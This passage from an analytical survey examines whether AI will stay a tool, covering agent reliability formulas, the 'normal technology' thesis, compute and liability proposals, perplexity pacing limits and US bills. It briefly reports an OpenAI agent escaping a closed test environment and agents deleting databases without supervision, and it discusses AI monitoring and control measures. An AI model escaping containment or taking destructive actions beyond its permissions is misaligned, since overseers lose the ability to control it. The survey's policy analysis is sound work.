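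Barak's figure of 99.9% no longer holds for every leading product. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* describes a coding agent whose later training used more computation than the training of its base model, which puts the predictor's share below half. But prediction remains important. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that, for the next version, improving the base model's predictions also improved the results of reinforcement learning. Cotra and Denain (2026) write in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's prediction loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, still holds a view much like Barak's. He writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that other methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor.

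This history supports Branwen's economic argument more than the others. Companies took only a few years to turn their predictors into agents, and they did so to have products to sell. They went furthest in programming, where users can test the results and undo most mistakes. The same change may therefore come more slowly where errors are serious and someone is liable for them.

Branwen's argument about learning held up less well. He had written that a tool trained on fixed data "cannot lift itself up by its bootstraps", yet prediction from fixed text produced the broadest AI systems that anyone had built. He was closer to the truth about the next stage, reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they previously couldn't do with any amount of computation at run time.

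Armstrong's argument remains largely untested, because developers gave their models tools and goals without needing a model to recommend it. The agents' success at longer tasks fits Soares's claim about persistence, but much of that persistence comes from scaffolds and prompts that people can change. Greenblatt's reassurance has weakened as developers have used more reinforcement learning. Kaplan sees a similar danger in limiting prediction alone. His article, quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), warns that companies would then rely more on reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

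## The view that technical limits and slow institutions will keep AI a tool

Pressure to turn tools into agents matters only if the agents work and people will rely on them. Technical progress might stop before agents can work reliably without supervision. Organisations, laws and habits might also change so slowly that people stay in charge of AI for decades, however good the technology becomes. In either case, AI would remain largely a tool even if nobody designed it to be one.

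### The OECD's stalled scenario

The OECD's paper on 2030 describes four plausible futures, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It draws on information up to October 2025 and assigns no probabilities. In "Progress Stalls", existing methods of building AI reach hard limits soon after 2025. Larger models might stop producing better results, developers might run out of computing power or data, or investors might withdraw. Nobody invents anything as important as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, so nothing replaces the existing methods.

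The resulting systems know a great deal and can do some university-level mathematics, but they lose coherence on longer tasks and can't learn new skills while in use. Their memory is limited to notes and snapshots. AI is then mostly a tool, because people have to write detailed prompts, supply the background and review the results.

The OECD compares a plateau in AI to the one in passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster because drag increases rapidly near the speed of sound. It lists several places where a similar barrier might appear in AI, but doesn't identify an existing one. It also lists evidence against a plateau. Between 2012 and 2023, the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, so some further improvement is likely even if larger models bring smaller gains than expected.

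The OECD quantified the plateau by doubling METR's 2025 estimates of AI's 50% time horizons. It appears to have rounded the results down in the published figures.

| Kind of task | METR's 2025 estimate | "Progress Stalls" in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific questions | 741 minutes | 1 day |
| Software engineering | 137 minutes | 4 hours |
| Mathematics | 119 minutes | 3 hours |
| Driving without intervention | 93 minutes | 3 hours |
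| Finding things on websites | 2.5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Using a computer | 1.8 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 1.8 minutes | 3 minutes |

The doubling is a convention rather than a forecast. At the rate of progress at the time, AI would have gained that much in about six months. Its time horizon on software tasks has since passed four hours.

An agent in this future has an even chance of writing a program that would take a programmer four hours, but only the same chance of completing a three-minute errand on a computer screen. Some of this gap between software engineering and ordinary computer use may come from the measurements. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) combined many different tests, and for some of them METR had only an AI's overall score. For those, it assumed a typical relationship between task length and success, and warned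 that this can produce large errors when the horizon is far from the usual length of a test's tasks.

The scenario's two variants are called "AI as a Narrow Tool" and "Simple AI Agents". The OECD rates AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, with 5 roughly equal to a person, and only two of the ratings change:

| | Problem solving | Metacognition |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 2 | 2 |
| AI as a Narrow Tool | 3 | 2 |
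| Simple AI Agents | 2 | 3 |

Metacognition is the ability to evaluate one's own reasoning, judge how confident to be and pick out the information that matters. A theorem prover or coding assistant that gets better at solving problems but lacks metacognition still veers off track when it has to chain tasks together, unless a person directs each step and can notice when the plan is failing. A system with metacognition can notice this itself and change course, so it can handle simple computer tasks alone even if it can't solve harder problems than before.

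### Why unreliability limits agents first

Someone who asks a chatbot a question sees one answer and can discard it. An agent builds each step on earlier ones, and a mistake near the start can ruin hours of later work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, modelled this by assuming that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. Its chance of success is then

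S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where t is the length of the task and h the 50% time horizon. Radioactive atoms decay by the same rule, with h as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Rearranging the formula gives the longest task that an agent can complete with probability p:

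t = h × log₂(1/p).

For the OECD's horizon of 4 hours, or 240 minutes, the results are:

- 90% success: 240 × 0.152, or about 36 minutes
- 99% success: 240 × 0.0145, or about 3.5 minutes
- 99.9% success: 240 × 0.00144, or about 21 seconds

These figures match Ord's rules of thumb, which put the 90% horizon at about a seventh of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon at about a seventieth. A company that can tolerate only one failure in a hundred would therefore give this agent only jobs that take a few minutes. It could still get four hours of work from the same model by having an employee divide the job into short pieces and check each one, but the company would then be using the model as a tool.

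Ord tested the formula, which predicts an 80% horizon about 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, against METR's data. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which was within the margin of error. The fit is worse for GPT-5, whose horizons of 26 and 137 minutes give a ratio of 0.19. This suggests that agents fail more often on short tasks than a constant failure rate would imply.

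Hamilton (2026) reanalysed the data with a formula that lets the failure rate change as a task goes on. Written with the same h, it is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

When k is 1, this is Ord's original formula. When k is below 1, failure becomes less likely the further the agent gets. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the correction in February 2026. Applied to a four-hour horizon, the values make a large difference:

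| Length of task | Success if k = 1 | Success if k = 0.6 | Success if k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 minutes | 99% | 95% | 86% |
| 36 minutes | 90% | 80% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

With k at 0.6, an agent would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 12 seconds, but it would do better on very long tasks than Ord first thought. The last column uses a person's value of k with the same horizon. Such a person would fail more often on short tasks and finish more of the long ones.

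The data can't determine the exact numbers. METR's own curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, but according to Ord it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. Hamilton estimated that testing such small failure rates would take more than 10,000 tasks. The 3.5-minute figure is therefore illustrative. But on all three curves, the tasks an agent can do reliably are far shorter than its 50% horizon.

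A falling failure rate also does not prove that agents recover from their mistakes. If some tasks are harder than others, agents will fail the hard ones early, and the failure rate among the remaining tasks will drop even if agents never correct an error. Hamilton found no link between a model's size and its value of k. Larger models fail less often overall, but the pattern of their failures is hardly any closer to the human one.

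### What checking and retrying change

These formulas describe a single attempt. Suppose an agent with a four-hour horizon gets an eight-hour task. With a constant failure rate, it succeeds 25% of the time, so it needs four attempts on average. If each attempt runs to the end, that is 32 hours' worth of work. Suppose instead that the task divides into 16 half-hour pieces, and a test after each piece catches every failure. Each piece succeeds 92% of the time and takes 1.09 attempts on average, so completing the task correctly takes about 8.7 hours' worth of work.

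*Agent economics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concentrates on the costs without such tests. The expected cost of repeating a whole task grows in proportion to

t × 2^(t/h),

while a person's wages grow only with t. Beyond a certain length people become cheaper, and even a large cut in the price of AI barely moves that limit. Frequent checks remove most of the exponential growth, at the price of paying for the checks.

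Dividing a task among several agents doesn't help by itself. *On economics of ASI agents*, another post on the forum, points out that if failure is most likely at the start, each new agent has to go through that risky period again. With k at 0.6, one agent would finish the eight-hour task 35% of the time, while two agents doing half each would both succeed only 25% of the time.

Retrying also works only if the failures are partly due to chance. GPT-5 always failed a third of the tasks near its horizon, and more attempts would not have helped with those. The errors must also be detectable and reversible. Programming suits these conditions well, because a failed test is easy to see and the old version of the code is easy to restore. A payment to the wrong person or a tactless letter may be hard to notice and hard to undo. If a program can do all the checking, the result is a dependable agent,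 so unreliability keeps AI a tool only where a person has to do some of the checking.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who evaluate AI agents at Princeton University, think that ordinary tests hide much of the problem. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, so a company could use it for those. Or it might fail unpredictably on 30% of attempts at any task, which would make it far less useful. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), from their research group, separates reliability from capability and divides it into four dimensions: whether an agent performs consistently, whether it copes with small changes in its surroundings, whether it can tell when it has failed, and how much damage its failures do.

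In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) reported that across models released over roughly two years, accuracy had risen dramatically but reliability had risen by only five to ten percentage points. He concluded that for now an agent can have any two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and running without supervision. He hopes reliability will keep improving.

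### Invention, application and diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge of AI, mainly for a reason that doesn't depend on technical limits. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people and institutions kept control of them. They present this view as a description of current AI, a prediction for the foreseeable future and a recommendation.

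The essay divides AI's path from the laboratory to the economy into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation, or application, turns those methods into products. Adoption is when people and companies start using the products. Diffusion is when that use spreads and deepens, which may require new laws, job descriptions and ways of organising a firm. A breakthrough in methods speeds up only the first stage.

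Each later stage has its own speed limit. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but over more than two decades, because developers could put more cars on the road only once the previous version was safe enough. Much of the knowledge in organisations is unwritten, so an AI product may have to learn it separately in each one.

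Safety concerns slow adoption further. The company Epic sold hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, such as estimating a defendant's risk of reoffending. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

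The last stage takes longest. When factories first got electricity, owners replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after owners rearranged buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan said in the keynote that the corresponding change for AI had barely begun, even in software.

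In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), also by Narayanan and Kapoor, adds that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. These numbers predate the spread of capable agents, but they support the distinction between having access to a technology and relying on it.

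The comparison with electricity is weak in one respect, because an AI agent might help a company rewrite its procedures or train its staff, whereas an electric motor couldn't help redesign the factory. That help could shorten the delay, but it would not by itself change a licensing law or settle who pays when something goes wrong.

### Intelligence, power and control

The essay also argues that discussions of superintelligence confuse intelligence with power, which it defines as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people in the ancient world but far more power, because they have inherited knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as one more tool of this kind. They therefore compare AI acting alone with people who use AI, and doubt that unaided people are the right standard.

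"AI as Normal Technology" argues that for some tasks, no amount of intelligence would help much because the world is hard to predict. It forecasts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people with simple software at predicting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Other tasks are limited by slow steps outside the computer. A medical trial, for example, may need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, even if an AI designed the drug.

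On this view, a capable system becomes powerful only if people give it the means to act, such as money, authority or access to machines, which LawZero calls affordances. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to limit these with methods that fall between approving every action and trusting the AI to have good values. Organisations can restrict a system's permissions, monitor and audit what it does, and build in automatic stops. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which high-speed trading programs are thought to have played a part, American markets adopted new circuit breakers that halt trading. According to the guide, such control doesn't require AI to share human values and "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The essay predicts that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs.

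Narayanan and Kapoor use "tool" differently from Karnofsky. They call AI a tool if people remain in control of it, even when the system carries out the actions. A coding agent that edits files all afternoon under an engineer's supervision is a tool by their definition but an agent by Karnofsky's. Their argument, if correct, shows that people will keep control of AI, but not that AI will only give advice.

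### Coding agents as a test case

Software engineering is a demanding test of the theory, since coding agents are among the most capable AI agents and few regulations restrict them. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) divides the work into three layers: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that engineers have tested and can answer for. AI has greatly reduced the work of writing code, but deciding what to build still requires an understanding of customers and the business, and delivering the product requires someone who is accountable.

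They cite *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of 100,000 developers on the website GitHub. Coding agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. Amdahl's law, which Branwen used to show why companies will remove human reviewers, predicts something similar. Narayanan estimates that execution was only about a third of the work. If AI made it instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would speed up by at most

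1 / (2/3) = 1.5.

Branwen and Narayanan can agree on this arithmetic. Branwen infers that companies will automate the remaining two thirds, because that is where the delay is now. Narayanan and Kapoor think much of it is judgement and responsibility, which companies can't hand over without losing control of their product. They compare the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who does none of the lifting but still runs the machine.

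Another of their sources suggests that supervision is currently worthwhile. In SWE-chat, a collection of sessions with coding agents, only 44% of the code the agents wrote survived into the versions that programmers saved. Code that people accepted with little or no review introduced security weaknesses at nine times the rate of code that people wrote alone. The programmers volunteered their sessions, so they may not be typical.

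Some teams already release software with hardly any human review, as the makers of the game Spawn do every hour. Narayanan and Kapoor think reports of unsupervised agents deleting databases make the news because running agents without supervision is unusual. They also admit that nobody has good data on how often people use AI for high-stakes work with poor supervision, and call this gap one of the most critical. Without that data, it is hard to check the claim that such cases are rare.

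If agents became dependable enough to need no supervision, the prediction that AI will remain a tool would depend on political choices. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people can "collectively choose to keep humans accountable" through norms, liability and law. In the keynote, Narayanan said that a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be dystopian even if the systems were well-behaved, and he urged people to prevent it.

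### Critics and replies

Scott Alexander, who helped write the *AI 2027* forecast, argues that if AI took over AI research, its abilities might grow so quickly that the history of slower technologies would offer little guidance. He also sees no reason to think that people are close to the best possible performance at forecasting, a skill evolution never selected them for. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that self-improvement can't remove obstacles outside the computer, and that human skill at forecasting comes from training, data and tools, which will keep improving with AI.

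The first reply is strongest for medicines, factories and government, where somebody has to run a trial, build something or change a law. It is weaker for mathematics, programming and AI research, since much of that work is done entirely on computers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement, and the keynote defended it only "unless and until" that happens. They expect early forms of self-improvement to help mainly with goals that a program can check, such as speed. An August 2026 essay in their list of essays, *At a glance*, gives early evidence from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

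oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will still be recognisable in 2035. But the LessWrong version of the essay objects to the step from gradual effects to a normal technology, because effects may be gradual only at first. The guide answers that Narayanan and Kapoor aren't sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They recommend treating AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, and they make no claim about what follows the period they describe. That narrows the disagreement, though it leaves open how long the period will last.

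Another critic thinks the name "normal technology" understates the role that the view gives AI. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Narayanan seems to expect AI to take over most of the decisions of a chief executive such as Tim Cook. When machines replaced muscle in the Industrial Revolution, people moved to work that used their brains. The critic asks what work will be left for people if machines do the brain work too. In an interview that Kling (2026) quotes in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, Narayanan says that AI will do any task that someone can specify precisely, and that people will keep the work between those tasks, such as finding out what needs doing next. He thinks people are unlikely to hand that work over to AI, because doing so could bring dangers nobody has foreseen.

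The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the argument about jobs but not the one about safety. AI can acquire dangerous abilities that its developers didn't expect, and Thompson thinks this may justify exceptional measures, such as stopping companies from selling a model. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, reply that rivals and open-weight models would match a restricted system within months, so governments should put more effort into protecting hospitals, power grids and other targets. They concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". So even if slow institutions delay hospitals' use of agents for years, criminals may still use them.

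### Why either argument can hold without the other

The technical argument limits what AI can do dependably, and the institutional one limits what organisations let it do. The smaller of the two decides how much work AI does by itself:

work handed over = min(what AI can do, what organisations allow).

Suppose AI could dependably do 30% of a hospital's work, but the hospital's rules, contracts and habits allowed it to do only 5%. If a new model could do 60%, AI would still do only 5% until the hospital changed. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor told readers disappointed by GPT-5 in 2025 that a weak model was not evidence for their thesis and that a breakthrough would not be evidence against it. Refuting the OECD's stalled scenario would not refute their argument, and a stall would not show that they were right about institutions.

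The two limits influence each other. Unreliability is one reason hospitals and companies hesitate, so more reliable agents would weaken both limits. Success in the laboratory might also attract the money and political support that institutions need to change.

The hospital could still move from 5% towards 30% if AI stopped improving. The OECD assumes that the use of existing AI keeps spreading while progress stalls, and Narayanan expects the obstacles to adoption to fall over a couple of decades even if models never improve again. By then AI might act on its own in many places where it now only advises, without being any more capable than it is today.

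## Proposals to keep AI a tool by rule or agreement

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge of AI largely because institutions change slowly. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, does not think this slowness will be enough. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the leading companies are racing to build AI that replaces people, and that AI will remain a tool only if governments stop them from building it.

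### Aguirre's limits on computing and his liability rules

Aguirre describes artificial general intelligence by three properties that share its initials: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. A protein-structure predictor is highly intelligent within one science, and a chatbot is general but mostly acts only when prompted. Aguirre worries about systems that combine all three. Such a system could take over a person's whole job, and competing companies and armies would have reasons to hand it more and more decisions. It could also do AI research and so help produce superintelligence, which he doubts anyone could control.

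LawZero similarly says that removing affordances, goals or intelligence makes a system safer. But Aguirre's list includes generality, so he can accept a superhuman program that acts alone if it does only one kind of job. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he uses "tool" for AI that people control, which covers more than AI that only advises. His chapter *Engineering the future* recommends closing the "Gates" to uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence while building many other forms of AI.

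The rules he proposes get stricter as a system gains more of the three properties.

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on the risk and the use |
| Strong in two | Registration with the government | Evidence that the risk of major harm is low, and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety plan | Guarantees that include controllability and an off switch nobody can remove |
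| Above a computing limit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The computing limits are 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. An operation here is a single step of arithmetic. A leading AI chip of 2023 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the limit on running a model equals about 100,000 of those chips at full speed. If a developer trained a model at that speed, it would reach the training limit after

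10²⁷ / 10²⁰ = 10⁷ seconds,

or 116 days. The prohibition would last until countries agreed to lift it.

A fixed limit on computation allows more capable models as methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that rate has continued, a training run of 10²⁷ operations in December 2026 can achieve what would have taken about six times as many operations when Aguirre published the essay 21 months earlier. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capabilities where they are.

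Aguirre also proposes strict liability for systems strong in all three properties. A victim would only have to show that the system caused the harm, whereas ordinary negligence law also requires showing that somebody was careless. Liability would be joint and several, so the victim could collect the full amount from any of the responsible companies, and executives could be held personally liable. Makers of more limited systems would face lighter rules, so a company could reduce its liability by removing one of the properties, for example by requiring a person to approve its model's actions.

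### A tool future described in advance

In August 2025 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, published two scenarios for 2035 in *AI Pathways* to show what such a choice could lead to. Aguirre was among the contributors. In the Tool AI pathway, people build powerful systems but keep them controllable and limit their autonomy. The other pathway relies on decentralised, defensive technology. Both include timelines, but Foresight offered them as starting points for criticism, not as forecasts.

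To test the scenarios, Foresight worked with the forecasting site Metaculus, which Aguirre also co-founded, on questions tied to the main milestones. A competition offered $5,000 to the eight people whose comments the judges found most insightful. It ended in November 2025, but the questions stay open for forecasts until 2030.

AI development has so far gone against the pathway's central condition. Sixteen months after publication, the leading models work as agents, and developers sell that autonomy as a product. The scenario could still come true by 2035, but governments would now have to take permissions away from agents that companies already depend on, which is harder than withholding them in 2025 would have been.

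### The case against fully autonomous agents

A narrower proposal would leave most agents alone. Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, sort systems by how much control a person gives up to the model:

- The model processes an input, and its output has no effect on what the program does next.
- The model chooses between branches that a programmer wrote.
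- The model chooses which function to call and what to give it.
- The model decides whether to take another step, and which one.
- The model writes new code and runs it.

Only the last of these levels is fully autonomous. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, and her co-authors at the company Hugging Face examined how each level affects values such as safety, privacy and truthfulness. They found that the risks to people generally grow with autonomy. For instance, an assistant needs access to someone's messages and calendar to be useful, and the more it is allowed to do without asking, the more damage it can do with that information. They saw no clear benefit from full autonomy that would justify losing human control.

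One example comes from 1980, when American warning computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. People recognised the alarm as false by comparing it with other warning systems, but a fully autonomous system might have responded to it. The example supports requiring human approval before irreversible actions, but it is less relevant to an agent that writes a program in a closed test environment, where an engineer can delete the result.

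The definition of full autonomy is also ambiguous. Coding agents routinely write and run new code, so on a literal reading companies have already built what Mitchell and her co-authors oppose. On a looser reading, an agent is fully autonomous only if its code can go beyond limits that people set, which would exclude most coding agents. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) instead reserves the term for AI that develops its own objectives. By that standard, an agent that ran a company for a year would not be fully autonomous if a person had given it the goal. A legislature would need to choose one of these meanings before it could ban fully autonomous AI.

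### Where a rule could apply

A government could regulate how developers train AI, how much computing power they use, what a finished system may do, or who pays when something goes wrong. None of these would completely stop people from turning tools into agents.

A rule about training could forbid rewarding a model for the results of long tasks. LawZero voluntarily follows roughly this rule with its Predictor. The rule would target the reinforcement learning that makes agents persistent. Inspectors would need the training records, because it is hard to tell from a model's weights how the model was trained. A user could still put a scaffold around a legally trained predictor, as Tallinn pointed out in 2011. If the model were open-weight, someone else could also do the forbidden training after its release. The original developer would have obeyed the law, and whoever did the later training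 might be anonymous or in another country.

Limits on computing power are the easiest to check, since a cluster of 100,000 chips fills large buildings and uses a great deal of electricity. But they don't distinguish oracles from agents, because chips perform the same arithmetic for both. A computing limit would prohibit a giant system that only answers questions and permit a small one that trades shares, sends emails and hires staff. Many open-weight models can run on a few chips, so neither of Aguirre's limits would affect agents built from those models. His liability and safety rules would have to cover them.

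Rules on what an AI may do without a person's approval come closest to the distinction between a tool and an agent. A law could require a person to approve every payment above a certain sum, every prescription or every use of a weapon. This would be easier to enforce in banks and hospitals, which regulators already inspect and which risk their licences if they ignore the rules. Elsewhere, a user may be able to remove the approval step by changing one setting. A company that provides a model over the internet can watch for this and cut off the customer, but nobody can cut off a model that runs on the customer's own computer. Approval can also become a formality. An employee who has to approve 2,000 actions in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each.

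Liability doesn't require regulators to define an agent in advance or inspect every system. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to keep its reviewers, but no company can pay more than it has. Suppose an agent has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is

0.0001 × $100 billion = $10 million a year.

A company worth $1 billion can lose only that amount, so a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of a ruinous accident gives it an expected loss of $100,000 a year. It would refuse to spend $1 million a year on human review, although the review would be well worth it to the public. Compulsory insurance or personal liability for executives would narrow the gap between the company's expected loss and the public's.

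Open-weight models complicate liability further. A developer may publish a model that only answers questions, and a stranger may add the scaffold and the harmful instructions. If only the stranger is liable, the victim may never find anyone to sue. If the developer is liable too, developers will probably stop publishing their most capable models. Copies already downloaded would remain, along with models from countries that don't enforce such liability judgments.

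Limits on computing are the easiest of these rules to enforce, but they have the least to do with whether AI acts. Rules about permissions address that directly, but they are the hardest to enforce outside licensed industries. A government could limit computing for the few largest developers and restrict permissions where mistakes are most dangerous. That would keep AI a tool in some areas, such as missile control or prescribing drugs, but not in general.

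### A plateau by choice

In late 2026 the leading AI companies began to discuss limiting how capable AI can become, whether it acts on its own or a person carries out the actions. Such limits would deliberately stop AI progress, or at least slow it.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much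 smarter than people AI can get*.

Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed a week earlier. It is another way of expressing a base model's prediction loss. If pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, then over N words

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would forbid developers from going below a certain figure.

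Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could cheat by artificially raising a model's perplexity. A very capable model that gave the letter Z zero probability would have infinite perplexity, because the logarithm of zero has no finite value. Auditors would notice that, but they might miss a subtler change. If a model with a perplexity of 8 gave a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ to just one correct word in every thousand, its perplexity would rise to about 9, with hardly any loss of ability. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model to reveal abilities its developer had hidden.

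The three researchers also worry about progress that companies make but don't use. If better algorithms doubled the value of a given amount of computation every eight months, a company that observed a limit for two years would have an eightfold improvement ready to use when the limit ended. Someone might also steal the unused methods. The researchers still support the proposal because the delay would give people time to work on safety, and because companies could lift the limit gradually or add limits on algorithms.

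Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's own prediction figures and offering to work on shared measures. But perplexity doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so, as Kaplan warned, companies that couldn't improve their predictors would put more effort into the training that turns predictors into agents. Larsen and his co-authors think existing base models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. A limit on perplexity could therefore lead to fewer new oracles and more capable agents.

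Anthropic has adopted some delays on its own. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on 30 November and postponed the training of the company's next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model as an AI researcher to improve later ones, but the rule doesn't restrict what customers do with the model during that time.

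The SAFE AI Act would turn voluntary limits into legal ones. Three members of the US House of Representatives, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline on 19 November. According to a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would create civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and states could adopt stricter rules. A discussion draft followed within two weeks.

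Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the draft bill would let CAISI, a government testing centre, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also limit the inputs to development, such as computing power, and require "meaningful human oversight". By their reading, CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would work inside the companies, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of the measures would start only after 18 months, and the bill is not yet law.

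A bound on growth would slow AI's improvement, but AI would still be able to do more by itself each year. If the centre let the 50% time horizon on software tasks double once a year, the horizon would grow from the 12 hours that the Government Office for Science reported for February 2026 to 96 hours in three years. Even a bound of zero growth would leave today's agents in use.

None of the proposals would keep AI a tool in the sense of leaving every action to people. Altman and Brockman's limits concern how capable AI is, and Kaplan's objections concern how to measure that. The SAFE AI Act comes closest, because it could require human oversight and would make developers liable for some of what their agents do. The oversight rule could keep people in charge of AI research, where Aguirre fears they will lose control first, while AI agents kept answering customers and writing ordinary software.

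As Hashim and his co-authors describe them, the two rival bills would do less on this point. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations without binding federal safety standards. A regulator could use either bill to block a dangerous agent, but neither distinguishes between advising and acting.

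### Competition and verification

Critics of all these plans object that whoever obeys a limit will lose to someone who doesn't. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and concludes that the rules must be shared. The Information doubts, in *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, that it will be easy to get every leading developer to agree. An agreement among American companies also would not bind Chinese ones.

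Aguirre answers that no country can win the race by building an AI it can't control, because it would lose power to the AI instead of gaining power over its rivals. If he is right, each side has a selfish reason to stop.

Whether the answer works depends on how likely the rivals think disaster is. Suppose two developers each get a value V if both keep to a limit. A developer that breaks it gains G if people stay in control, but with probability d they lose control and each developer loses D. Breaking the limit pays if

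(1 − d) × G − d × D > V,

which is the same as d < (G − V) / (G + D). With V = 4, G = 10 and D = 20, the threshold is 20%. A developer that puts the risk at 5% will race, and one that puts it at 50% will not, provided that it trusts the other to hold back.

Without that trust, fear of disaster isn't enough. If the other developer is going to race anyway, holding back doesn't prevent the disaster. At a risk of 50%, the cautious developer expects to lose 10 by standing aside. If it joins in and the two share the gain, it expects

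0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 20 = −7.5,

which is a little better. Two developers that both believe Aguirre could therefore still race, and each would need to see that the other had stopped. These numbers leave out much that matters, including how joining the race might itself raise the risk, but they show why supporters of limits spend so much effort on verification.

Computing power is the obvious thing to verify, because a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Aguirre suggests chips that report their location and can't join a large cluster without a licence. Checking what the chips are used for is harder. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes restricting only the computing that makes AI more capable, so that companies can use the rest for safety work. Companies would then have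 a reason to relabel capability research as safety work. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let real capability research through, and they note that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as capability research.

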